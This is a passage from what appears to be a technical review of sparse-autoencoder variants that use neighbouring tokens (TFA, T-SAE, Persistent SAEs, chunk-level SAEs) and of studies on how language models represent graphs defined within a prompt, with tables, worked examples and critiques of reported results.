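Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and three kinds of SAE on activations from one billion tokens of the Pile, after scaling the activations to an average length of 1. They trained every SAE from scratch because the ready-made ones they tried gave inconsistent results.

An earlier version of the paper gives two different layers for Gemma-2-2B, 15 in the main text and 12 in the discussion. The appendix of the conference version gives layer 12 for Gemma and layer 15 for Llama-3.1-8B, counting from zero. Lubana and colleagues also say they chose layers about halfway through each model, which fits layer 12, so the 15 for Gemma is probably a mistake.

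The table shows the results for Gemma on simple stories, web text and code. The error is a scaled mean squared error, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. "Prediction only" is a version of TFA without the novel component.

| Method | Error: stories | Error: web | Error: code | Variance explained: stories | Variance explained: web | Variance explained: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 60% | 69% | 65% |
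| TopK | 0.155 | 0.144 | 0.154 | 71% | 78% | 75% |
| BatchTopK | 0.152 | 0.139 | 0.149 | 72% | 79% | 75% |
| Prediction only | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 29% | 40% | 33% |
| TFA | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.152 | 73% | 79% | 75% |

TFA reconstructs stories slightly better than the BatchTopK SAE, web text equally well, and source code slightly worse, which is a modest result for a method with an additional, unrestricted code. On web text, the BatchTopK code and TFA's novel code each use about 160 to 260 features per token, and TFA's predictable code uses roughly 2,000 more.

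The prediction-only version probably performs poorly because its attention layer can only combine what earlier activations contain, so it loses words like "spoon" in the example. Lubana and colleagues instead say that predicting the next activation is harder than reconstructing it, but the attention layer already receives the activation it is supposed to predict.

### How much of the predictable component is constant?

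In the full method, the predictable component accounts for most of the reconstruction's length but little of its variance.

| Text | Share of norm: predictable | Share of norm: novel | Variance explained: predictable | Variance explained: novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 76.2% | 23.5% | 11% | 64% |
| Web | 80.5% | 19.5% | 17% | 66% |
| Code | 74.2% | 26.0% | 14% | 65% |

Lubana and colleagues say that the predictable component's share of about 80% agrees with their earlier projection result. But the earlier result was a share of variance, and the corresponding shares of variance here are 11% to 17%.

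A constant vector can produce this combination of great length and little variance. If the activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1), their mean (10, 0) accounts for 99% of their squared length and none of their variance. Activations in language models have a sizeable mean, and TFA's equations contain no constant term to represent it. The predictable code can easily represent it, because TFA does not penalize features there and every earlier activation contains the same mean.

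The reconstruction results allow a rough estimate of the mean's size. On web text, the BatchTopK SAE has a reconstruction error of 0.139 and misses 21% of the variance. If the error is a fraction of the total squared length and has no constant part, the variance is 0.139 / 0.21 = 66% of the squared length, which leaves 34% for the mean. The same calculation gives the mean 46% for stories and 40% for code. A mean of this size could make up much of the predictable component, but not all of it. If the variance was calculated within each text, the constant part would be that text's average, which could contain information about its topic.

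Other results suggest that the predictable component is more than a constant. Lubana and colleagues subtracted the mean code before comparing codes within stories, and the predictable codes still differed from one event in the plot to the next. The predictable codes had a similarity (CKA) of 0.75 with the slowly changing part of the activations and 0.18 with the fast part, while the novel codes had almost exactly the reverse. In its standard form, CKA ignores anything that all tokens share, so a constant could not produce a similarity of 0.75.

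Lubana and colleagues also report an error for each component on its own, about 0.5 for the predictable one and about 4 for the novel one. They conclude that the predictable component is mainly responsible for the low overall error. But a reconstruction of all zeros would have an error of 1 relative to squared length, and the novel component is too short to have an error four times that. The two figures must be on a different scale from the errors in the first table, so they are weak support for the conclusion. Subtracting the mean activation before training and measuring the shares again would settle the question more directly.

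### Many features, few directions

The predictable code is dense, but its features do not vary independently. If a code has the values (1, 2, 3) at one token and (2, 4, 6) at another, all three features are active both times, but the codes lie along a single direction. The effective rank estimates how many directions a set of codes spans, and would be 1 for a code that never changed. Lubana and colleagues found an effective rank of about 20 to 30 for the predictable codes and about 390 to 410 for the novel ones.

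A low rank is partly expected, because an average of the past changes slowly if the attention weights also change slowly. Those weights formed blocks in which neighbouring tokens attended to the same stretches of text. When Lubana and colleagues reduced the dimensions of the matrices Q, K and V, the reconstruction stayed about as good.

The two codes share a dictionary but mostly use different features from it. The predictable code uses about 2,000 features and the novel code about 8,000. In preliminary tests by Lubana and colleagues, giving each code its own dictionary in advance led to similar ranks and a slightly lower loss.

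The predictable code uses so many features at once that it is hard to read one feature at a time. Lubana and colleagues instead examine how similar the codes are at different tokens and plot them in two or three dimensions. They apply these methods to stories, dialogues, garden-path sentences and graphs defined in a prompt. For the novel code, they use the standard method of collecting the passages that activate a feature most strongly. The features they show, for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang, look much like those of ordinary SAEs, but these are selected examples. The researchers leave systematic interventions on the codes to future work.

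### Two components that compete

Despite its name, the novel component seems to include some information that could be predicted from the past. On web text, the prediction-only version explains 40% of the variance, while the predictable component of the full method explains only 17%. The gap is similar for stories (29% against 11%) and code (33% against 14%). More than half of the variance that the attention layer can explain on its own therefore seems to move to the novel component when the two are trained together.

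The loss allows this because it depends on the sum of the two components, not on how much each contributes. In the kitchen example, a novel code with a budget of two could be (2, 0, 1). The predictable code could then be zero and the reconstruction would be perfect, slightly better than with the intended split. Only the sparsity budget discourages this solution, and a larger budget discourages it less.

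Lubana and colleagues observed the two components competing during training. At first, the novel component did most of the reconstruction, because reconstructing an activation directly is easier than building it from earlier ones. As the dictionary improved, the predictable component became useful, and after a chaotic period it took over most of the reconstruction. In some runs, the novel component suddenly took over again and the predictable one became useless. This was rare with Gemma but frequent with Llama, where replacing TopK with BatchTopK made training stable. The conference version describes its Llama runs as unfinished, so they only suggest that the Gemma results carry over.

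As a remedy, Lubana and colleagues suggest a loss with two parts, inspired by Kalman filters, an older method for tracking a changing signal. One part would measure how well the predictable component reconstructs the activation alone, and the other how well the novel component reconstructs the remainder:

loss = average over t of [ |xₜ − Dpₜ|² + |(xₜ − Dpₜ) − Dnₜ|² ]

In the kitchen example, the intended split would have a loss of about 1, and the split that leaves everything to the novel code would have a loss of 5. Training would then push the predictable component to explain as much as it can. It would also push the attention layer to make more use of the query's information about the current token, so this change would not turn TFA into a forecast.

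TFA also works less well in deep layers. At layer 26 of Llama, about 81% of the way through the model, the predictable component never dominated. This fits Lubana and colleagues' suggestion that deep layers discard context. But the novel component also dominated in the failed runs at the middle layer, so the deep-layer result could be another case of unstable training. Measuring how much variance the prediction-only version explains at each layer would help separate these explanations, because that version has no second component to compete with the predictable one.

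Finally, TFA keeps the independent prior of ordinary SAEs only for the novel codes. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the novel parts need not be independent. For example, a surname that appears for the first time and is split into three tokens introduces related new information at all three. The prior allows correlated codes, as it does in ordinary SAEs, so the more important change is that TFA doesn't penalize the predictable code.

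### A comparison by another group

Luo and colleagues trained TFA on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B to compare it with their own method, the Persistent SAE, which learns a decay rate for each feature. Every method had 16,384 features and was trained on the same number of tokens. TFA's novel code had a budget of 20 features per token.

| Model and method | Variance explained | Description score | Parameters (millions) |
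|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 94% | 0.91 | 25.2 |
| Pythia, Persistent SAE | 93% | 0.93 | 25.2 |
| Pythia, TFA | 91% | 0.74 | 1,086.4 |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 73% | 0.87 | 75.5 |
| Gemma, Persistent SAE | 73% | 0.89 | 75.5 |
| Gemma, TFA | 62% | 0.78 | 1,111.6 |

The description score measures how well automatically generated descriptions fit the features. For TFA, the score covers only the novel code, so the lower scores cast some doubt on the claim that novel features are as easy to interpret as ordinary ones.

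TFA's attention layer adds about 1.07 billion parameters to the dictionary. This is the size of four 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, as one would expect if the layer works on codes instead of activations. The parameter count would then grow with the square of the number of features, so doubling the features would quadruple it. The smaller attention matrices that Lubana and colleagues tried could presumably keep the count much lower.

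In a second test, Luo and colleagues let each method use only the 20 largest contributions to its reconstruction. The BatchTopK SAE still explained 93% of the variance for Pythia and 72% for Gemma, but TFA explained only 24% and 29%. TFA's full codes had on average about 2,660 active features for Pythia and 3,680 for Gemma. This test puts TFA at a disadvantage because its predictable code is designed to be dense and low-rank, so the number of active features overstates how many directions the code uses. Luo and colleagues left TFA out of their main evaluation because standard SAE measures are not directly comparable for it.

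The first comparison is more damaging, since TFA could use its full code and still explained less of the variance. It also conflicts with the original results, in which TFA matched the BatchTopK SAE on the same model, layer and collection of texts. The two studies used different budgets (20 features against roughly 200), and a layer with a billion parameters may need more training tokens than an ordinary SAE. The outcome may also depend on tuning, because the novel component can easily take over, and Lubana and colleagues say they did little tuning themselves. Developers of a rival method also have less reason to tune TFA than their own method. Training TFA with several budgets and more data would show whether its reconstruction is worse in general or only under the conditions Luo and colleagues chose.

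## Other dictionaries that use neighbouring tokens

TFA puts context into a dense code that is hard to interpret one feature at a time. Several other designs keep a sparse dictionary and use neighbouring tokens in simpler ways. T-SAE trains some of its features to activate similarly on adjacent tokens. The Persistent SAE lets each feature's value fade gradually instead of resetting at every token. Chunk-level SAEs encode the average activation over a stretch of text.

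### T-SAE: features that agree on adjacent tokens

Bhalla and colleagues assume that topic and meaning stay much the same from one token to the next, while grammar changes quickly. In "Whales feed their calves on milk", a feature for marine biology should be active throughout, but a feature for plural nouns only at "Whales" and "calves". Before training, they designate 20% of the dictionary as high-level features and the rest as low-level ones. Training then minimises

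loss = |x − D_H z_H|² + |x − Dz|² + αC

Here x is the current activation, z is its code, and D is the dictionary. D_H and z_H are the high-level parts of D and z. The first term trains the high-level features to reconstruct the activation on their own, and the second lets the low-level features fill in what those features miss. Both terms come from the Matryoshka SAE, an earlier design that nests a small dictionary inside a larger one.

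The new part is the contrastive term C, which compares N pairs of adjacent tokens from a shuffled batch. If uᵢ is the high-level code at the current token of pair i, and vᵢ the one at the token before it, then

C = −average over i of log [ exp(s(uᵢ, vᵢ)) / (exp(s(uᵢ, v₁)) + … + exp(s(uᵢ, v_N))) ]

plus the same expression with the roles of u and v exchanged. The function s is cosine similarity.

Suppose a batch has two pairs, one from a text about whales and one from a text about tax. If the high-level codes match within each pair and have nothing in common across pairs, the fraction is e/(e + 1) = 0.73, and each half of C is 0.31. If all four codes are identical, or if they change so much from word to word that even neighbours have nothing in common, the fraction is 1/2 and each half is 0.69. C therefore discourages both high-level features that never change and those that change at every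 word.

T-SAE uses neighbouring tokens only in training. Once trained, it computes each code from a single activation, as an ordinary SAE does. The method therefore changes which information the dictionary picks out of an activation without giving the dictionary any more input.

Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAE on the Pile for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features, a sparsity budget of 20 and α = 1. T-SAE explained 75% of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 76% for a BatchTopK SAE. To measure smoothness, they took each feature's largest jump between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the model's activation, so lower scores are smoother. For Gemma, the high-level features scored 0.10 and the low-level ones 0.15. The whole dictionary scored 0.13, the same as the BatchTopK SAE, so T-SAE separates smoother features from rougher ones without making the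 dictionary smoother overall.

### What the high-level features capture

Bhalla and colleagues tested what the codes contain by using sparse probes on exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. For each token, the probes predicted the subject of the question, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. T-SAE did clearly better than ordinary SAEs on subject and source question, with little or no loss on part of speech. The same pattern appeared in both models and on two other collections of text.

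The result for subject is stronger evidence than the result for source question. No probe can identify a question that was absent from its training data, so tokens from every question must appear in both the training and test sets. A probe can then succeed merely because tokens from the same question have similar codes, and C trains the features to have this similarity.

In a variant of the method, Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random earlier one, fewer than 25 positions back, instead of its immediate neighbour. For Pythia, this made the features better at identifying a passage but not its topic. The score for source question rose by 0.11, while the score for subject fell by 0.02 and the score for part of speech fell by 0.10.

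They also replaced C with a penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring codes, which lowered the score for source question by 0.10 and the score for subject by 0.07. So the comparison with unrelated texts seems to matter as well as the similarity between neighbours. Enlarging the high-level group to half of the dictionary raised the score for source question by 0.09 and lowered the score for part of speech by 0.08, nearly the same effect as using random earlier tokens.

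The two groups are only partly separated. Low-level features carry less information about subject, but both groups predict part of speech about equally well. The separation may also depend on details of training. When Luo and colleagues trained their own T-SAEs, the high-level features for Gemma were again smoother than the low-level ones. For Pythia, the high-level features were less smooth, at 0.18 compared with 0.11 for the low-level ones (lower is smoother). Bhalla and colleagues had measured 0.09 and 0.17. Luo and colleagues gave the two reconstruction terms different weights, which may or may not explain the discrepancy.

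### Spliced passages and steering

To show how T-SAE responds to abrupt changes of subject, Bhalla and colleagues joined a passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and a passage from the Bhagavad Gita, and plotted the most active features at each token. T-SAE's features changed where the passages met and stayed fairly steady within each one. One feature that was active in the Gita passage had the automatic description "Worship and spiritual practices". The top features of a Matryoshka SAE fluctuated from token to token and were active in all three passages.

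In a second example with four passages, some T-SAE features stayed active after the text had moved on to an unrelated subject. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model itself retains earlier context, which T-SAE then reveals. This is plausible because the encoder has no access to earlier tokens. But training also pushes features to stay the same from one token to the next, so it may favour directions that change only after a delay. Probing the raw activations for the old subject after each change of passage would show how much of the carry-over comes from the model.

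T-SAE also did well at steering. Bhalla and colleagues chose 30 features, raised the value of each while Gemma was writing, and had another language model grade whether the intended concept appeared and whether the text was coherent. T-SAE balanced the two better than a Matryoshka SAE trained for the comparison and a ready-made SAE. Gemma still described a patient when T-SAE's feature for medical case reports was set to a high strength, but it produced a long string of repeated digits with the matching Matryoshka feature. Steering applies a feature at every token, which suits T-SAE's features because they are trained to stay active. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the ready-made SAE is less even, because its features had narrower descriptions that a text was less likely to match.

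Bhalla and colleagues applied T-SAE to pairs of chatbot responses that people had ranked for harmlessness. Features for crime and violence were more active in the rejected responses, as expected, but so were features for formal language and quotations. The formal language and quotation features turned out to reflect length, since rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and preferred ones 38. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) later used T-SAE to follow features for calculation and multi-step reasoning during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

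### Persistent SAEs: a memory for each feature

T-SAE's designers decide in advance how many features should change slowly. In a Persistent SAE, training sets a rate of decay for every feature. Luo and colleagues first compute a value aₜ for each feature from the current activation, as in a BatchTopK SAE, and then update a running state:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

Each feature has its own λ, which ranges from 0 to just under 0.999. The state is 0 at the start of a text. The dictionary reconstructs the activation from h instead of a. A feature with λ close to 0 behaves as in an ordinary SAE, while a high λ makes the state an average over many recent tokens. Training raises a feature's λ only if carrying the feature's value forward helps reconstruct later activations.

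When a feature stops being active, its state shrinks by a factor of λ at each token. The number of tokens it takes to fall by half is

half-life = log 0.5 / log λ

which gives 1 token for λ = 0.5, about 7 for λ = 0.9 and about 690 for λ = 0.999.

Most of the learned half-lives are very short. For Pythia-160M, the median λ is about 0.13 and the 95th percentile is about 0.44, so at least 95% of features have a half-life of less than one token. When Luo and colleagues used a single λ for the whole dictionary, its learned value was about 0.04, which leaves almost no memory of earlier tokens. This fits their earlier finding that the previous token's features barely improve an ordinary SAE's reconstruction.

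Some features have longer half-lives. Luo and colleagues' examples of slow features in Gemma have a λ between 0.77 and 0.92, or half-lives of roughly 3 to 8 tokens. These respond to subjects such as cosmology and ethnic conflict, while the fast examples respond to fixed strings such as "all of". Larger models tend to have longer half-lives, but the median λ for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia is only 0.34.

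The spread of decay rates does not seem to be an artifact of training. The distribution was nearly the same across five starting values for λ and across training sequences of 32 to 512 tokens. Features with a higher λ also persisted longer on the measure Luo and colleagues had used for ordinary SAEs.

In the comparison with TFA, the Persistent SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a BatchTopK SAE. But the sparsity budget of 20 applies to *a*, not to the state *h*, which for Gemma has about 560 non-zero values per token. With only the 20 largest values of *h*, the Persistent SAE explains 69% of the variance, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE.

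The Persistent SAE's slow features are harder to describe than its fast ones. The description scores of 0.93 and 0.89 in the comparison with TFA cover only the fastest half of its features. Across all features, the scores are 0.86 for Pythia and 0.85 for Gemma, slightly below those of the BatchTopK SAE. The slowest 1% score 0.84 and 0.79.

### Do slow features track the subject?

Luo and colleagues joined segments of exam questions from five subjects and trained linear probes to identify the current subject at each token. They trained and tested the probes on different source documents. For the Persistent SAE, they could give the probe the slowest features first, so choosing features required no subject labels. The table shows the AUC for Gemma with 1% of the features and with all of them. The moving averages apply the same update rule to the code of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE after training.

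| Code | Order of features | Variance explained | AUC with 1% | AUC with all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Random | 73% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, moving average with λ = 0.9 | Random | 25% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, moving average with learned λ | Slowest first | 73% | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | Random | 73% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | Slowest first | 73% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

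The slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's features, 164 in total, identify the subject almost as well as the full state. Learning λ after the features have been trained does not achieve this, so the features and their decay rates need to be trained together. But when all features are used, a plain moving average of an ordinary SAE's code identifies the subject better than the Persistent SAE does, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.83. The moving average reconstructs activations badly, which is a problem for a dictionary but doesn't matter to someone who only wants to follow the subject of a text.

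The comparison with 1% of the features gives the Persistent SAE an advantage, because the plain BatchTopK features come in random order. Taking the most persistent BatchTopK features first would be a fairer baseline. Luo and colleagues' own persistence measure can score every feature of an ordinary SAE without labels, although they say that ordinary SAEs have no persistence structure by which to rank features.

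In another test, they joined one sentence from each of four subjects and compared the codes of every pair of tokens. For the slow features' states, the average similarity was 0.57 higher within a sentence than between sentences. The gap was 0.14 for T-SAE's high-level features and only 0.03 for the slow features' values before averaging. Averaging could account for much of the 0.57 gap, because neighbouring states share most of their history and would resemble each other even if the features had nothing to do with the subject.

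Another experiment by Luo and colleagues avoids this problem. They followed each segment of exam questions with a new document, once on the same subject and once on a different one. They then looked at the "partners" of each feature active in the first segment, which are the features that tend to be active near it in ordinary text. The partners were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. Randomly chosen features with similar decay rates and activity showed no such difference.

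Decay alone could not carry information that far, at least for the listed features. With λ = 0.92, less than 2% of a state is left after 50 tokens. A slow feature that follows a subject for hundreds of tokens must therefore keep reactivating, because the model's activations still reflect the subject. Luo and colleagues think slow decay and reactivation probably both contributed in their test on AI agents, where slow features helped a monitoring model detect malicious instructions long after they had appeared.

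### Chunk-level SAEs: one code for a whole passage

Averaging can also take place before the encoder. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, take two adjacent chunks of text, A and B, from one document. Each is between 32 and 512 tokens long, and the model processes them separately, so the activations in B contain nothing from A. The SAE then encodes the mean activation of a chunk, μ_A or μ_B, in a single code. If f(μ) is what the dictionary reconstructs from the code for μ, the two main versions minimise

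Mean-Chunk: |f(μ_A) − μ_A|²

Cross-Chunk: ½ ( |f(μ_A) − μ_B|² + |f(μ_B) − μ_A|² )

Mean-Chunk reconstructs the passage it receives, and Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbouring passage. A subject shared by both passages can help Cross-Chunk make this prediction, but wording that appears in only one of them helps little. Joint-Chunk does both tasks, using the full code to reconstruct the passage and half of the dictionary to predict the neighbouring one.

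Averaging helps a code of limited size include slowly changing concepts. Suppose again that each activation has five components of length 2 for the current word and one of length 1 for the scene, so a code limited to five components leaves out the scene. If the word components point in unrelated directions from token to token, they mostly cancel in an average over 64 tokens, and each shrinks to a length of about 2/√64 = 0.25. The scene component keeps its length of 1 and becomes the largest of the six, so Mean-Chunk can learn the scene from reconstruction alone.

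Wang and colleagues compared these designs with a BatchTopK SAE and a T-SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an openly available model. Every dictionary had 65,536 features and a budget of 128, and was trained on the same billion tokens. They used a judge model to assess 1,000 randomly chosen features from each dictionary, based on ten passages that strongly activated each feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of its passages shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Of the sampled features, 34.8% were high-level for Mean-Chunk, compared with 17.2% for the BatchTopK SAE and 16.8% for the T-SAE.

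The T-SAE figure needs careful interpretation because the design reserves 80% of the dictionary for low-level features. T-SAE would have scored only 20% even if every high-level feature had passed and every low-level one had failed. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether the high-level features do what their name suggests.

A retrieval test used each dictionary to match a passage with another one from the same document, among 749 candidates of equal length. The two passages shared few words. The right one was among the five best matches for 77.0% of passages with Cross-Chunk and 64.1% with T-SAE, the best of the token-level SAEs. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Cross-Chunk's lead is not surprising, since it was trained to predict a neighbour from the same document, which closely resembles the test. Cross-Chunk was also the best at sorting scientific papers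 into eight fields, with 82.9% accuracy on papers from later years than the training examples.

### Backtracking without the word "wait"

The largest gap concerns reasoning. People and models sometimes abandon one approach to a problem and try another, which researchers call backtracking. The word "wait" often signals it, but backtracking can also occur without the word, as in "That road is closed, so we'll turn round", and "Please wait here" involves no backtracking.

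Wang and colleagues searched each dictionary for one feature that responded to backtracking and one for each of four other reasoning patterns, including planning and induction. They then rewrote the test passages to remove the cue words while keeping the reasoning. Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while the features from the BatchTopK SAE and T-SAE detected less than 5%.

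They also wrote passages that kept the cue words but removed the reasoning, and averaged two rates over all five patterns: how often a feature detected reasoning without cues, and how often it stayed below its threshold when only the cues were present. A detector that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The BatchTopK SAE scored 46.6% and T-SAE 25.9%. T-SAE's chosen features seem to have responded to the cue words, although T-SAE had the best detection rate on the original passages. Joint-Chunk scored between 59% and 64% with three of the weightings that Wang and colleagues tried.

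These scores describe only the chosen features. The search used original passages, where cue words and reasoning usually occur together, so a feature for "wait" could easily have been chosen. Another feature in the same dictionary, or a combination of several, might detect backtracking without relying on that word. Including rewritten passages in the search would test this. All the results come from a single layer of a single model.

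### What the designs fix in advance

Wang and colleagues mention two designs in which the structure of the text determines how much text each code covers. The turn-averaged SAEs of Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average activations in conversations to find high-level features. The step-level SAEs of Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstruct one step of a model's written reasoning at a time, given the text before it. In principle, a step-level code can leave out information already in the earlier text, much like TFA's novel code.

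| Design | Fixed before training | Text used to compute a code | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SAE | Share of high-level features | Current activation only | Quick changes in high-level concepts |
| Persistent SAE | Form of the decay | Current and earlier activations | Sharp boundaries |
| Mean-Chunk and Cross-Chunk | Length of the chunks | One whole chunk | Order and place within the chunk, and earlier text |
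| Turn-averaged SAE | Borders between turns | One whole turn | Changes within a turn |
| Step-level SAE | Borders between steps | One step and the text before it | Changes within a step |

Suppose a story moves abruptly from a kitchen to a garden, and a Persistent SAE has a feature for each with λ = 0.9. If each feature has the value 10 throughout its scene, the kitchen state falls from 10 to 9 at the first garden token, while the garden state rises from 0 to 1. The kitchen state stays larger for six tokens, so someone who identified the scene by the larger state would place the change six tokens late. The token-wise values, a, switch immediately, so reading them alongside the states, h, would avoid the delay.

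T-SAE can blur a boundary in a different way, because C pulls the codes of adjacent tokens together even when the tokens come from different speakers. If turns in a chat average 50 tokens, this happens for about one pair in 50. Because these pairs are rare and the encoder takes only the current activation as input, the code can still change abruptly at a boundary, as it did in the spliced passages.

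A chunk-level SAE encodes the average activation over a chunk, so its code cannot show at which token something happened. A chunk with 32 tokens about a kitchen followed by 32 about a garden can have the same mean as one in the opposite order. Activations do depend on word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" may have different means, but the code still doesn't locate the difference. A concept present at only 4 of 64 tokens shrinks to a sixteenth of its size in the mean. The model also processes each chunk separately in these experiments, so the activations lack anything defined in earlier chunks.

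Despite their names, most of these methods make little use of token order. Shuffling the activations within a chunk doesn't change their mean, and swapping the two tokens in every pair doesn't change T-SAE's contrastive term. Cross-Chunk predicts in both directions. These methods use the fact that two tokens, or two chunks, come from the same part of the same text. The Persistent SAE, like TFA, does distinguish earlier tokens from later ones.

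A crosscoder could preserve more of the order. The one used on Claude 3.5 Haiku spanned several layers, but the same method could cover several neighbouring positions instead. Each feature would have a separate direction for each position, so it could represent a change from kitchen to garden differently from the reverse. The number of weights would grow with the number of positions, and the designer would again have to choose the window length in advance.

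All these designs treat lasting information as a sign of context, which suits topics, scenes and speakers. But some context-dependent concepts change at every token. The character count in a line, for example, rises with each word and drops to zero at each line break. T-SAE's contrastive term would discourage high-level features from tracking this count, a slow feature would mix the current count with earlier ones, and a chunk's mean would average over several lines. An ordinary SAE has none of these biases, and some of its features track the count.

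## Concepts learned within a prompt as a test

A feature for cosmology can recognise a passage on the subject partly because cosmology has its own vocabulary, which the model learned in training. A graph invented for a single prompt removes this help, because the model cannot have learned its links in training. Suppose a researcher places nine ordinary words on a grid and links each word to those directly beside, above or below it:

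| apple | sand | milk |
|---|---|---|
| car | book | rain |
| tree | door | lamp |

A random walk along the links might produce "apple sand book rain milk sand". In the next prompt, the researcher can rearrange the words so that each one has new neighbours. A long walk visits "book", which has four neighbours, about twice as often as "apple", which has two, so word counts indicate how many neighbours a word has. But only the order of the words shows which words are linked.

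### How the grid appears in the activations

*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee et al., 2025) introduced this test for language models. The experiments mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, with words arranged in a 4 × 4 grid, a ring of 10 or a honeycomb of 30. For the ring, the prompt contained randomly chosen pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. After each word, the model should predict one of that word's neighbours, and accuracy is the total probability it gives to them. If the last word is "apple" and the model gives 0.5 to its neighbour "sand" and 0.3 to its other neighbour, "car", the accuracy is 0.8.

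Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages using principal component analysis. As the prompt grew to 1,400 words, the 16 averages at layer 26 came to form a recognisable grid. When the graph was a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but at about layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the circle, as they were in the graph. Smaller Llama and Gemma models gave similar results.

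The plots are only pictures, so the researchers also calculated the Dirichlet energy, which is low when linked words have similar activations:

E = sum over linked words i and j of |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

Here hᵢ is the average activation of word i. The energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues conclude that the model first learns the structure of the graph and then uses it to make valid predictions. They also prove that if the averages had the lowest possible energy for a given amount of spread, plotting them along their first two principal components would produce a drawing of the graph.

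An intervention gave some evidence that the model uses this geometry. The researchers changed the first two principal components of the last activation to match the average for a different word, the target. On the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three components raised the figure to 68%. Park and colleagues describe the causal link as strong but incomplete.

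They also tested words that already have an order. Llama represents the days of the week in a circle, so they put the seven days on a new ring in which neighbours were not consecutive days. The first two principal components of the activations still showed the usual order of the week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions nevertheless followed the new ring, so a structure can guide the output without dominating the activations.

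### Comparing SAE and TFA codes

Lubana and colleagues used the task to compare ordinary SAEs with Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), which splits each activation into a predictable component, rebuilt from earlier activations, and a sparse novel one. They gave Gemma-2-2B walks of 500 words on 3 × 3 grids and plotted the principal components of the SAE codes and of both types of TFA code. TFA's predictable codes formed a clear grid, while its novel codes and the SAE codes showed the grid only partly.

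This comparison uses two-dimensional plots. If an SAE's code held the grid in its third and fourth components, as the activations did for the days of the week, the plot would not show it. Comparing the Dirichlet energy of the full codes, scaled by their overall spread, would be fairer.

Lubana and colleagues then tried to change the model's predictions. They projected the activation at the last word of a walk onto the principal components from the plots and replaced this projection with the one for a target word, which changed only a few coordinates of the activation at one token. When they used the predictable component, the predictions shifted to the target's neighbours for four of the nine words. They write in the main text that no other code made such edits possible, but report in the appendix that two of those four words also responded when they used the novel component.

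Four out of nine is 44%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 73% (using Wilson's formula and treating the words as independent trials). For the novel component's two out of nine, the interval is about 6% to 55%. Even four successes against none would be weak evidence that one method is better. If chance alone decided which of two methods succeeded at each of four words, one or the other would win all four in one of every eight experiments.

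The result also needs to be compared with the success rate without any intervention, because words on a small grid share neighbours. "Sand" is next to both "apple" and "milk", so a model that predicts "sand" after "apple" would seem to have moved to "milk" even if the intervention did nothing.

### Copying earlier words

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model can solve the task without representing the graph. Induction circuits, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, copy from earlier text using two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to each activation. An induction head uses this information to find the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word. If "apple sand" has appeared before,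 the circuit predicts "sand" when "apple" appears again. In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so copying always gives a valid answer.

Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it. Their baseline assumes that a copier gets full marks once the current word has appeared in the prompt. For a graph of n words and a prompt of l words, they estimate the probability of this as

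p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

With 25 words, p reaches 87% after only 50 words of context. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, which fit neither this curve nor a second one that required two earlier occurrences. But the mismatch rules out only a copier whose confidence jumps from none to full after one or two examples. A copier whose confidence grows gradually with repetition could also improve slowly at first.

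To test his explanation, Arditi set the output of selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B to zero and measured accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid.

| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Removing the top 32 induction heads left the grid in the plots intact, even though accuracy fell by more than half. The geometry alone is therefore not enough for good predictions. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads disrupted the grid, which suggests that these heads create it.

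### One step of averaging

Arditi explains the grid as a by-product of mixing each word with the one before it. The word before "apple" is always "sand" or "car". Averaged over many occurrences, the activation at "apple" therefore contains something of "apple" plus a mixture of its neighbours. He writes this as

new vector of word i = vector of i + average of the vectors of i's neighbours

For the 3 × 3 grid above, suppose that each word starts with a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, so no word is closer to one than to another. After one step,

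apple becomes apple + ½(sand + car)

sand becomes sand + ⅓(apple + milk + book)

milk becomes milk + ½(sand + rain)

lamp becomes lamp + ½(rain + door)

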